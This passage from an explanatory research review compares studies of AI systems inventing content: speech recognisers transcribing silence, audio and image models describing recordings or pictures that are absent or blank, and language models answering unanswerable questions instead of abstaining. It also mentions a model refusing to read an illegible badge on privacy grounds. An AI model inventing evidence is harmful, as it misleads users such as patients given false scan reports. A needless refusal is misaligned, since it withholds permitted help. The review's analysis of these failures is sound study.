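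Length seemed to matter more. Barański and colleagues cut or spliced 200 of the recordings to fixed durations. Whisper wrote text for 52.1% of the 1-second versions, 11.6% at 10 seconds, 27.4% at 20 seconds and 62.3% at 30 seconds. About 84% of the outputs at 1 and 30 seconds were among the 30 most common phrases, compared with 47% at the lengths in between. A lack of sound can't explain the stock phrases at 30 seconds, because a recording of that length fills Whisper's whole window. The 10-second figure is also hard to reconcile with the category experiment, where the rate works out at about 41% across 8,272 clips of the same length. Duration clearly changes the output, but 200 recordings are too few to establish how the rate varies with length.

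Because the same phrases recur, Barański and colleagues built a filter from them called the Bag of Hallucinations. A phrase goes on the list if it appeared more than four times and is improbable in ordinary English, with a log-probability below −10 under their Wikipedia language model. The list includes "Thanks for watching" but not "Thank you" or "so", since deleting those would damage too many real transcripts. The filter first collapses repeated text and then deletes any listed phrase.

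They tested the filter on speech with new noises added before or after. The word error rate fell from 104.8% to 17.1% (it can exceed 100% because every invented word counts as an error). Much of the gain probably came from collapsing repetitions, as about 70% of the hallucinations they detected in the unfiltered transcripts involved loops. They also report that no hallucinations remained, but this is less impressive than it sounds because they detected hallucinations with the filter's own list and loop check. The filter does not remove "thank you", the most common hallucination.

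### Five versions compared

Zolkepli ran five versions of Whisper on 1,810 clips: 42 of silence (room tone at six volumes and seven durations), 600 of music and 1,168 of other sounds whose labels show they contain no voice. Three are OpenAI's own, including turbo, which has four decoder layers compared with 32 in large-v3. The other two are Malay versions trained partly on non-speech audio. The columns for silence, music and other sounds give the share of clips for which each version wrote words.

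| Version | Silence | Music | Other sounds | Any output, even a full stop | Spoken phrases recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| large-v2 | 85.7% | 98.7% | 98.8% | 100% on all three | 63.6% |
| large-v3 | 61.9% | 97.0% | 89.9% | 100% on all three | 69.8% |
| turbo | 59.5% | 96.7% | 80.7% | 100% on all three | 68.0% |
| Malay large-v2 | 35.7% | 69.7% | 76.0% | 64.3% to 77.8% | 31.3% |
| Malay turbo | 16.7% | 31.0% | 9.3% | 9.4% to 31.7% | 41.1% |

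The column for other sounds is the most reliable. Each silent clip accounts for 2.4 percentage points, so large-v3 and turbo differ by a single clip on silence. Some of the music may contain singing, in which case words could be the right output.

Zolkepli also used 4,421 clips from real recordings in which a speech detector found no speech. All three OpenAI versions wrote words for nearly every clip. This result means little for large-v3, because Zolkepli had used that version to find recordings that cause hallucinations. Zolkepli then compared the outputs with a list of 40,891 known hallucination phrases in 100 languages. Exact matches made up 53.6% of the outputs for large-v3 and 72.1% for turbo, compared with only about 18% to 22% on clips with speech from the same corpus. Some matches may come from the same recordings, because the list includes the phrases that Barański and colleagues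 collected and both projects drew heavily on AudioSet. Even so, a large part of Whisper's output on audio without speech is stock text.

The last column of the table shows results for the opposite error, deleting real speech. Zolkepli used synthetic voices to speak the stock phrases in 6,267 clips and 83 languages, and measured how many each version transcribed. Across the five versions, those that wrote more over non-speech also tended to recover more of the spoken phrases, with a correlation of 0.63. Zolkepli concludes that models that write little over non-speech delete real speech, while models that transcribe speech accurately also write over silence.

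Five versions are weak evidence for a general trade-off, since a correlation that strong would arise by chance about one time in four. Among OpenAI's three versions the relationship is reversed, as large-v3 and turbo produce text for less non-speech audio than large-v2 and recover more phrases. The correlation depends on the gap between OpenAI's versions and the Malay ones, which could also come from the damage that specialising in Malay did to other languages. On ordinary speech in 58 languages, both Malay versions had a typical character error rate above 100%, compared with 7.5% for large-v3. They probably missed some of the phrases because of that specialisation. In a separate test, Malay turbo deleted the speech in 58% of clips of repeated words, which is better evidence of oversuppression.

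### Why rates for one model differ so much

Measurements of large-v3 differ in their audio, their decoding settings and what they count as an output. The highest rate comes from *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025), in which large-v3 produced text for 99.97% of the clips in UrbanSound8K, a collection of 8,732 recordings of city sounds, each up to four seconds long. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* reports 76.1% for the same collection.

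| Source | Audio | No-speech rule | What counts | Rate for large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barański and colleagues | mixed sounds, no music | default settings | letters or digits | 40.3% |
| *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* | UrbanSound8K; ESC-50; part of FSD50K | on, threshold 0.6 | any text | 76.1%; 44.3%; 21.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | UrbanSound8K | none described | any text | 99.97% |
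| Zolkepli | part of FSD50K | apparently off | words | 89.9% |
| Zolkepli | part of FSD50K | apparently off | any text | 100% |

UrbanSound8K allows the closest comparison, because both papers counted any text. The main visible difference is the no-speech rule. If it accounts for the whole gap, it removed the text from about a quarter of the clips and left invented text on the rest. On FSD50K, another collection of everyday sounds, the gap is much wider, from 100% to 21.4%. However, the two papers selected different clips from it, and the lower figure may be a misprint, since the same table has an identical value for Whisper's small version. Larger versions do not necessarily write invented text less often. With the rule on, the small version wrote text for 12.3% of the UrbanSound8K clips and the medium version for 14.5%, both far below the rate for large-v3.

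In Zolkepli's figures for large-v3, the choice between counting words and counting any output changes the rate by a factor of 1.6 on silence and 1.1 on other sounds. This is too little to account for the differences of more than tenfold that Zolkepli attributes to that choice. The no-speech rule and the choice of audio must explain most of those differences.

A hallucination rate also doesn't measure how serious the hallucinations are. In the test by Wang and colleagues, 55.2% of the clips were transcribed as the single word "so", and only 8.5% of the hallucinations were longer than five tokens. In the data from Barański and colleagues, "so" made up just 3.8% of the hallucinated transcripts. The default rule may have discarded most of them, or short city sounds may be especially likely to produce the word, but neither paper tests these explanations.

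Decoding settings also affect how often models hallucinate. Beam search tracks several candidate transcripts at once and picks the one with the highest overall probability. Radford and colleagues used five candidates to reduce looping. When Barański and colleagues tried this on recordings that combined speech with other sounds, hallucinations became more common. Where the sounds did not overlap the speech, the rate rose from 19.5% of files with one candidate to 28.2% with five. Loops stayed at about 15% of files, but phrases from the Bag of Hallucinations rose from about 5% to 15%. This fits the idea that the phrases come from a learned prior, because a more thorough search for probable text finds more of them.

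The design of the recogniser may matter even more than its settings. Wang and colleagues ran the UrbanSound8K clips through Conformer-CTC, a recogniser with a blank token, and it produced text for 13.5% of them. The two models differ in both training data and design, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed to the lower rate, but it does show that a speech recogniser need not invent text for nearly every such clip.

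### Audio language models on wordless clips

Audio language models take a recording together with a written question, so they can answer that nobody is speaking. *HalluAudio* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 192 items without intelligible speech, using the question "What does the speaker say in the recording?" Llama-Omni2 was right 99.9% of the time, but the other ten were right less than 9% of the time, including GPT-4o-Audio at 6.0% and Gemini-2.5-Flash at 2.1%.

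These scores are hard to interpret. Zhao and colleagues print every model's answer for one of the clips. Llama-Omni2 replied that it had no access to the recording, which was false, and they list the reply as an error. Its score of 99.9% suggests that the automatic scoring usually accepted such replies. If so, the score is weak evidence that the model can detect missing speech. Some answers from low-scoring models were harmless. Kimi-Audio replied "I don't know", and Pengi replied "static", which is a fair description of noise.

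Six of the eleven models invented speech for that clip. MiMo-Audio reported "Thank you for watching!" and Phi-4-Multimodal reported a request to subscribe for more videos, much like Whisper. Qwen2-Audio reported "Kids are talking by the door", which is one of two scripted sentences in RAVDESS, a widely used collection of acted emotional speech. GPT-4o-Audio produced a passage about rising tuition costs. Only Step-Audio-2-mini correctly answered that the clip contained white noise. The question implies that someone is speaking, just as a question about "this chest X-ray" implies that there is an image, so a neutral question might have produced fewer inventions.

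In *MECAT*, Niu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models to describe the speech in two silent segments. Three correctly reported no speech in both: Qwen3-Omni-Flash-1201, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Pro. The newer Gemini-3-Pro was right about one segment, but for the other it described a man delivering "a dramatic monologue" in a hushed tone. Gemini-3-Flash described speech in both, including a man counting in Spanish before a guitar began to play. Audio Flamingo 3 reported "Thank you" both times. Two clips are far too few to rank the models, but they show that a newer model can fail where its predecessor succeeded. The newest models in either benchmark date from late 2025.

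Gemini-2.5-Flash did well on one benchmark and very badly on the other. This may be because the clips and questions differed, or because the audio did not always reach the model in the HalluAudio tests. In two of the other printed examples, it replied that it could not access the audio or asked for the recording. If audio was missing in the tests, some of the model's errors were responses to having no recording rather than to silence.

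### From test clips to ordinary recordings

The share of ordinary transcripts that contain invented text depends both on how often a recogniser writes text for non-speech clips and on how often recordings have long gaps in speech. An hour of audio has about 120 windows. If three of them contained no speech and Whisper wrote text for 40% of such windows, the transcript would contain about one invented passage on average. A recording without long gaps might contain none.

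Non-speech audio can also spoil the transcript of a recording that contains speech. Barański and colleagues took 80 recordings, about 10 seconds long on average, that Whisper had transcribed correctly, and added other sounds before the speech, after it or both. Loops or listed phrases appeared in 0.3% of the resulting files when each added sound lasted 1 second, 11.9% when it lasted 10 seconds and 44.5% when it lasted 30 seconds. The increase was steepest once a file exceeded 30 seconds and so needed more than one window. Pure silence caused hallucinations in 17.1% of files, nearly as many as the 21.1% for other sounds. The researchers chose these additions because they trigger many hallucinations, so the percentages are probably too high for everyday recordings, though long gaps are likely to have a similar effect there.

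Tests on isolated short clips also miss effects that carry over from one window to the next. In a long recording, Whisper's predicted timestamps determine where the next window starts, and the model may receive the previous window's text as context. Radford and colleagues warn that an error in one window can harm transcription of later windows.

The published rate that applies to a working system depends on its software as well as its recordings. Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a program companies use to run models, offers no settings for the no-speech, log-probability or compression thresholds. If a company runs Whisper on vLLM without first removing stretches that contain no speech, the rate on those stretches will probably be closer to the 99.97% that Wang and colleagues measured than to the 40.3% from Barański and colleagues.

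## Image models given blank, missing, wrong or ambiguous pictures

An image model can correctly answer a question about a missing picture, whereas any words in a transcript of silence are wrong. Tests of image models therefore have to measure both how often a model answers without evidence and how often those answers are correct.

According to Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Yash Goyal and colleagues found in 2017 that question-answering models often got questions right from the wording alone. Goyal's team responded with a more balanced set of questions that made guessing less successful. In 2018, Anna Rohrbach and colleagues reported that captioning models mentioned objects that are usual for a scene but were missing from the picture. They introduced a measure called CHAIR, which tracks how often a description mentions objects the image doesn't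 support. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) still use it in *Seeing without Looking*.

### Questions about pictures nobody attached

Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions, with ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, birds, number plates and circuit diagrams. They sent the questions without images to models including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. A response counted as a mirage if GPT-5 judged that it neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed any uncertainty. On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time. This rule can slightly overcount mirages, because it would include a confident general answer that described no image.

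The invented details differed from model to model. Asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Asked to name a celestial object, one model answered Saturn, another Mars and a third the Moon. Gemini-3-Pro said a non-existent newspaper was in Spanish, while the same model on a lower thinking setting said it was in Chinese. The question alone apparently doesn't determine the answer. However, these are single responses sampled with some randomness, so they can't show how much of the variation comes from differences between the models.

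Rates rose further when Asadi and colleagues added an instruction that developers often use in evaluations, "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data", with most models producing mirages for 90% to 100% of the questions. The instruction is meant to keep answers faithful to the image, but it also implies that there is an image. Adding a line that gave the number of attachments as one had a similar effect, even in the companies' own chat applications, which otherwise detected the missing image more often than the same models called directly by software. Software attaches similar labels to messages, so a failed upload could plausibly leave a label with no picture.

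To see which diseases a model invents, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image: a skin mole, an ECG (a trace of the heart's electrical activity), a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. They repeated each request 200 times, always stating that there was one attachment. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common single results, but diseases together were more common than either. Many of the diseases would need immediate follow-up.

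This skew fits the idea that a model fills in the kind of image that usually accompanies such a question. It is less clear that the skew is a bias, because people who ask for a "final diagnosis" of their own scan are more likely to be ill than people in general, and the experiment did not compare Gemini's invented diagnoses with its diagnoses of real scans from such people. Some medical mirages involve no disease. When asked in Phantom-0 whether a missing chest X-ray showed anything abnormal, GPT-5 wrote a formal report of clear lungs and a normal heart. For a patient whose scan failed to upload, a false normal report could be more dangerous than an invented disease.

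### Right answers without the image

Asadi and colleagues define a model's mirage score on a benchmark as its accuracy without the images divided by its accuracy with them. They tested four models on six benchmarks. Averaged over benchmarks, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy when the images were removed. Averaged over models, the scores ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks, with the medical benchmarks towards the top.

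These scores include lucky guesses. In the tests by Lan and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-32B answered 96% of the questions in POPE correctly with the image and 50% without it, for a mirage score of 52%. But POPE asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, so random guessing would also get 50% right. Guessing inflates the score less when there are more answer options. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions with five options, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with images and 43.8% without them, for a mirage score of 71%. Subtracting the 20% that random guessing would score from both figures lowers the ratio to 57%. That is still more than half, so the text of these questions gives away many of the answers.

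Asadi and colleagues also state that in every pairing of model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy gained by adding them. By their own counts, this is false for Gemini-3-Pro on MicroVQA and on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of medical examination questions. On MicroVQA, the model answered 335 of the 1,042 questions correctly (32.1%) without images, and adding the images raised its accuracy by 36.7 percentage points. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points with them.

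The strongest counter-evidence comes from Singla and colleagues. They had Gemini-2.5-Pro write four new questions about each of 540 images from 21 public benchmarks, including one written from the image alone. Six open models answered 40% to 69% of the original benchmark questions correctly with the images but only 5% to 9% without them, which works out to mirage scores of about 10% to 15%. On the new questions, their accuracy without images was 1% to 9%.

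Differences in the questions and the models might explain the gap between these scores and the 60% to 99% in the earlier study. Most of the questions used by Asadi and colleagues were multiple choice, which makes guessing easier. Singla and colleagues ran the test without images only on the smaller open models, because commercial ones would have cost too much. A larger model with more knowledge of medicine, or of the benchmarks themselves, might guess better.

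Low accuracy without images also does not mean that mirages are rare, because a model that declined every question and one that confidently invented a wrong answer every time would both score zero. The results of Singla and colleagues show that some benchmarks require the image, but they do not show how often models invent one when it is missing.

Image models may learn about pictures partly from ordinary text. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, trained language models on text alone and then connected them to an image encoder. Models trained on more text generally answered questions about images better. Text describing the visual world helped, but the benefit soon levelled off. A model trained on radiology reports could therefore describe a plausible fracture even if it had never been trained on a matching X-ray.

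### A text-only model that beat radiologists

Asadi and colleagues tested how well a model could answer questions about chest X-rays from text alone. They trained a small language model that cannot process images, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On the held-out test, it outscored every leading image model they compared it with and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. Some of its written explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones.

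This result undermines the benchmark, because its questions and answer options must contain patterns that reveal the correct choice. It is weaker evidence about the leading models or the radiologists. The small model was trained on 100,000 questions from the same source, while the radiologists presumably relied on the X-rays rather than on patterns in the questions.

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean for existing benchmarks. It runs every model being compared without images, removes any question that at least one model answers correctly, and then compares the models on the remaining questions with the images restored. Applied to three models and three benchmarks, it removed about three quarters of the questions.

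| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

The percentages are accuracy with images before and after filtering. The order of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks.

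The drops overstate how much the models depend on text, because the filter also removes lucky guesses. If three models guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions, so B-Clean would discard nearly half of a benchmark even if its text contained no clues to the answers. It keeps only the questions on which every model guessed wrong. If a model is unsure what an image shows and falls back on the same guess, it will be wrong again. This may be why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the filtered MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from chance. Asadi and colleagues warn against reading the filtered scores as absolute measures of ability.

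### Does a model that imagines an image work differently?

GPT-5.1 was less accurate when a note told it to guess, and Asadi and colleagues infer from this that the model has two operating regimes. In one, it guesses cautiously. In the other, it behaves as if it had an image and picks up cues that it otherwise misses.

The difference is probably real. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, the model did better without the note in 23 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two. If the note had no effect and the subjects were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in a thousand times.

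But the note about the missing image also included instructions to "Take your best guess based on your knowledge" and to write down a reason for the choice. It followed a system prompt with instructions to answer from the image provided, which contradicted the note. Any of these changes could lower accuracy. For example, a model told to rely on its knowledge might be less likely to exploit quirks in how a benchmark words its correct options, which would lower accuracy without the model having a second mode of operation.

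Another of their results shows that these scores are sensitive to wording. Gemini-3-Pro became more accurate without images when the prompt named the benchmark, even though the name doesn't indicate whether an image is present. Wording could therefore explain the existing data, which come from one model and one version of the note.

A better experiment would test the parts of the note separately. One prompt could add only the statement that the image is missing, and another could add only the request for a best guess with a reason. If only the first lowered accuracy, being told about the missing image would be the likely cause. That result still would not show that the model has two internal modes. Showing that would require measurements inside the model, such as those *Mirage Probes* (2026) attempts.

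### Blank and wrong pictures

Models can also be given a picture that doesn't help them answer the question. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 19,004 samples from ten domains, including chest X-rays, scanned documents and video. They asked each question with its correct image, with a different image of the same kind, with an image from another domain, and with a black image. The models included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K3, the newest for which any study here gives a mirage rate.

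The published rates run from 57.3% to 75.0%, but these are shares of all samples, including the quarter with the correct image, so a model that answered every question would score 75%. As a share of only the samples with blank or wrong images, the rates are 76% to 100%. Every model tested, including the three newest, therefore answered at least three quarters of the questions for which it had no valid picture.

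Miah and colleagues then changed the prompt so that the model also had to classify the picture as related to the question, unrelated or blank. The stronger models caught many of the invalid pictures, while weaker ones still labelled most pictures as related. Qwen2.5-VL-72B classified 88.7% of the inputs correctly. With the ordinary prompt, however, every model, including this one, had answered at least 76% of the questions with invalid pictures. Qwen2.5-VL-72B could evidently identify most of these pictures as invalid, but it usually answered anyway when the prompt didn't ask for a classification.

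Ahmed and colleagues used the same kinds of blank and wrong images but a stricter definition of a mirage. Their judge, GPT-5.5, received a caption of the picture the model had been given. It did not count a response as a mirage if the response pointed out the problem or accurately described an unrelated picture. Ten open models had mirage rates between 45.0% and 88.2% before any extra training. This rule probably explains part of the difference from the 76% to 100% in the other study, since a model that accurately describes the wrong picture has at least used the image.

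Responses are hardest to score when the model is given a wrong image of the right kind, such as another patient's chest X-ray. Unlike a black square, it looks like a valid input. Two people who checked a sample of the responses disagreed on 46 of 140 cases with a wrong image from the same domain, compared with 13 of 140 with a blank one.

### Removing the evidence by degrees

Lan and colleagues tested whether models rely on all the details of an image by randomly deleting some of the image tokens, the vectors that the encoder passes to the language model. If models did rely on all the details, their accuracy should fall steadily as more tokens are deleted. Deleting 75% of the tokens lowered accuracy on POPE by only about 3% for two smaller models, Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. Two larger models did not decline steadily, and both did slightly better with a quarter of the tokens deleted than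 with all of them.

This doesn't mean that the models ignore the picture. The encoder also gives each token information about other parts of the image, so the remaining quarter of the tokens may still describe most of the scene. POPE is also an easy test, because a rough impression of the image is often enough to tell whether there is a dog.

When a test removes the image also matters, because a late cutoff can make a model look as if it never used the image. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, blocked a model's access to the image tokens only after it had processed the question. Short direct answers lost no measurable accuracy, because the model had already absorbed the image information it needed while reading the question. Answers with written reasoning became less accurate. Lan and colleagues avoided this problem by deleting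 image tokens before they reached the language model.

They also damaged the images by blacking out part of the picture or mixing it with random noise. In a separate run, they let the models answer "unknown" as well as yes or no. The table gives POPE accuracy when the models had to answer yes or no, followed by how often they answered "unknown" when that was allowed.

| Model | Accuracy: intact | 75% black | 75% noise | No image | "Unknown": 75% black | 75% noise | No image |
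|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 81% | 60% | 50% | 5% | 81% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 94% | 80% | 54% | 57% | 9% | 78% | 0% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 95% | 77% | 75% | 51% | 2% | 16% | 0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 98% | 80% | 71% | 50% | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97% | 78% | 71% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 95% | 77% | 65% | 50% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94% | 76% | 72% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

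Accuracy falls as evidence is removed, but most of the models hardly abstain more often. Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-3-12B are the exceptions. Under heavy noise, the accuracy of their forced answers fell almost to chance, and when they could answer "unknown" they did so about four times in five. With no image at all (last column), that accuracy was again close to chance, but they never chose "unknown". Visible damage to the image, rather than the lack of information itself, seems to have triggered their abstentions.

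The probabilities behind a model's answers are more sensitive to missing visual evidence than the answers themselves. Lan and colleagues measured how strongly each model preferred "yes" to "no" as the difference between the two answers' log probabilities. When they blacked out the object that the question asked about, the preference for "yes" weakened but often remained, so the answer stayed the same. Without any image, the models had little preference either way.

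Much of the remaining support for "yes" comes from the object's surroundings. With the object's own pixels blacked out, the models still answered "yes" to 67% to 94% of the POPE questions. Some of these answers are reasonable, because a black patch in the shape of a dog is good evidence of a dog. Blacking out the whole rectangle around the object, which also hides its outline, lowered the rate to between 44% and 84%. When an image generator replaced the object with something unrelated, six models still reported the original object 27% to 63% of the time. Rohrbach's captioners behaved in much the same way, although they were far less capable.

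The same habit is useful when the object is there but hard to see. A train blurred by its own motion, for example, is easier to recognise from the platform and tracks. Wu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *LanP*, collected 170 photographs of objects obscured by blur, bad weather, distance or other objects, and tested models from 2023 and 2024 on them. They asked one yes-or-no question with the answer yes and one with the answer no about each photograph, and gave credit only if a model got both right. GPT-4o succeeded on 94% of the blurred images and 90% of those with poor weather or darkness, but on 78% of those with partly hidden objects, where many questions required counting. Wu and colleagues conclude that developers should not simply weaken a model's prior knowledge to prevent hallucinations. This is a fair point, because a model that infers a train from its platform is making the same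 kind of inference as one that infers a dog someone has edited out. However, readers can't tell from the answer alone which parts the model saw and which it inferred.

### Names and times that nobody could read

A picture can be clear but lack the one detail that matters. For *Tone Matters*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) generated 600 images of this kind, such as identity badges with illegible names and clocks with no readable time. They gave three open models five increasingly forceful prompts, and human annotators checked whether the responses contained an invented name or time.

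For all three models, invention rose sharply between the first prompt and the second, then fell at a later point that differed between models. Hong and colleagues describe this as an effect of tone, but the first two prompts also set different tasks. The first is a yes-or-no question about whether the name or time is clearly visible, while the second is an instruction to transcribe it. In one example, a model answered "No" to the first prompt and then read the same watch as approximately 3:13. As with the mismatched pictures, the model could report that the evidence was missing when asked directly, but it invented an answer when the prompt implied there was something to read.

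A model that invents less under the most forceful prompt has not necessarily recognised the problem with the picture. One response to an illegible badge refused to give the name because doing so might "compromise privacy and security". This implies that there was a name to protect, but the annotation rules count any refusal as free of hallucination.

*LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 800 images and nine open models. From the mildest prompt to the most forceful, the share of responses with invented content rose from 38.6% to 63.8% for DeepSeek-VL-7B and from 21.4% to 37.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B. InternVL2.5-8B stayed at about 14%. Gemma-4-E4B rose from 1.5% to 13.5% at the middle prompt, then fell to almost zero.

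The 200 added images show scenes in which an expected object is absent, such as a speaker at a podium without a microphone. For these images, some of the stronger prompts instruct the model to answer "present" whenever it is uncertain. A model that complies is following instructions, so counting its answer as a hallucination is questionable. An automated check also found that 83 of the 800 images did not clearly match their intended design, so some answers counted as hallucinations may be correct.

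Given a clock with no readable time, one model answered 10:10 and added that advertisements for clocks and watches often use this time because it looks symmetrical. Photographs of clocks set to 10:10 are presumably common in training data, so a learned prior would produce this answer. Under the most forceful prompt, though, the model answered 9:07 for the same clock.

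## Language models given unanswerable or empty prompts

An unanswerable text prompt usually looks like any other question. What it lacks varies, and so does the right response.

Some prompts leave out a fact that the answer depends on. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a problem that asks for (1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3 minus 1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3) but never defines ⊗, except as an operation that combines two nonzero numbers. The person asking can probably supply the definition, so the most useful response is to say what is missing.

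Other questions rest on a false premise. "Why did Albert Einstein win the Nobel Prize for relativity?" has no answer, because he won it for explaining the photoelectric effect. More detail from the user wouldn't help, and a bare "I don't know" would leave the mistake uncorrected.

A question about the plot of a nonexistent novel also has a false premise, but the model can rarely be sure of that, because it can't distinguish an invented title from the title of an obscure real novel it hasn't learned about. Replying that it doesn't know the book is therefore safer than replying that the book doesn't exist.

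Some questions have answers that nobody knows, such as who baked the first loaf of bread. In these cases, the model should say that the answer is unknown, so that the user knows to stop looking. If the model has only failed to learn somebody's birthday, the user can still look it up.

### What AbstentionBench measured

In 2025, Kirichenko and colleagues tested models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, mixed with answerable ones. They considered 82 existing datasets and kept 17, which range from web searches and medical cases to moral dilemmas. They made three more by taking problems from mathematics and science benchmarks and deleting the context given before the question. A word problem about a shopper might then read only "How much change does she get?"

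The main comparison covered ten models from 2024: GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and seven open models with between 7 billion and 405 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B classified whether each response abstained, and its classifications matched human labels for 88% of a sample. The broad definition of abstention included "I don't know" as well as caveats and partial answers that stated what the model could not determine.

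Recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained, ranged from nearly 100% on a set of famous unknowns to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. The models handled only questions with unknown answers well. A plausible reason is that people usually describe famous mysteries as unsolved, so a model that follows its prior will do the same. Its training data contain no such description of a newly truncated word problem.

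Larger models did not abstain noticeably better. Average recall barely changed between the 8-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen 2.5 32B had the best averages, but no model led on every dataset.

Training after pretraining had a clearer effect. Kirichenko and colleagues compared successive versions of Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Recall generally rose as the model learned to imitate example responses and then to favour the responses people preferred, but on questions with missing context it dropped sharply during the imitation stage. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the example prompts rarely lacked context. If so, the model had the same gap in its training as image models never trained on questions without a picture. The last stage, which rewarded answers that software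 could check, reduced abstention again.

They also compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill 70B and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B respectively. Recall was 24% lower on average in the reasoning versions, and it fell even in mathematics and science, which reasoning training emphasises. Letting s1.1 reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512 made its answers more accurate, but its recall did not improve on one set of incomplete mathematics problems and got worse on another. Similar experiments with o1 gave mixed results.

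Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that rewarding models for correct answers pushes them towards definite answers. The Tülu result supports this, but the two reasoning models are weaker evidence because their developers trained them to imitate written reasoning rather than rewarding them directly. If nearly all of that reasoning ended in an answer, imitation alone could have taught the models to produce one.

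The judge was normally given only a model's final response. When it was also given the reasoning, it found more expressions of uncertainty, even where the final response was definite. But precision fell, because the models also expressed doubt about answerable questions. Doubt in the reasoning is therefore an unreliable sign that a question is unanswerable, especially in s1.1, whose developers encouraged it to stop and reconsider.

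A system prompt that described when to abstain raised recall in both ordinary and reasoning models without significantly reducing precision. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that such a prompt can fix what they call models' "fundamental inability to reason about uncertainty", but their result suggests that "inability" is too strong. The prompt contains no information about any particular question, so if it makes a model abstain mainly on the right ones, the model must already have been able to recognize some of them. Similarly, the image model Qwen2.5-VL-72B identified most invalid pictures when asked to, but otherwise answered questions about them.

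### Why accuracy and abstention can move in opposite directions

Benchmarks measure accuracy on answerable questions and recall on unanswerable ones, so a model that becomes more willing to answer can improve in accuracy while getting worse in recall.

Suppose a test has 100 answerable questions and 100 that lack a necessary fact. A model answers 70 of the answerable questions, 60 of them correctly, and abstains on 70 of the unanswerable ones. Its accuracy on the answerable questions is 60% and its abstention recall is 70%. Further training then makes it answer every question without adding to its knowledge, and it guesses correctly on 10 of the 30 answerable questions it used to skip. Its accuracy rises to 70% and its abstention recall falls to zero.

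Abstention depends on more than a model's willingness to answer. Among the models Kirichenko and colleagues tested, the more accurate ones abstained more often on GSM8K-Abstain, a set of school-level word problems with the context removed. This makes sense because solving a word problem involves keeping track of its quantities, which makes a missing one easier to notice.

The relationship reversed on FreshQA, a set of questions about current facts. Kirichenko and colleagues counted a question as unanswerable if its answer had changed since the models' training data ended. More accurate models abstained less often on these questions, probably because they had learned the old answers better and had no sign that those answers were out of date.

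### Mathematics with a missing premise

Explicit permission to abstain has only a limited effect. Liu and colleagues told five open reasoning models to add no assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. They took the problems from SUM, which alters competition problems, for example by deleting a key fact or the question itself, and from UMWP, a set of simpler word problems that is also included in AbstentionBench.

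| Model | SUM: abstention on unanswerable problems | SUM: accuracy on answerable problems | UMWP: abstention on unanswerable problems | UMWP: accuracy on answerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 62.0% | 30.7% | 77.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 69.7% | 47.7% | 90.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 70.4% | 49.7% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 60.9% | 80.0% | 94.3% |
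| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 66.6% | 82.3% | 94.3% |

A model's skill at competition problems predicts little about how often it abstains on unanswerable ones. Qwen3-8B was the least accurate model on SUM's answerable problems but abstained on nearly half of the unanswerable ones. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was almost nine percentage points more accurate but abstained less than half as often. In each pair of models from the same family, the larger one abstained more, though the gap was as small as two percentage points on UMWP.

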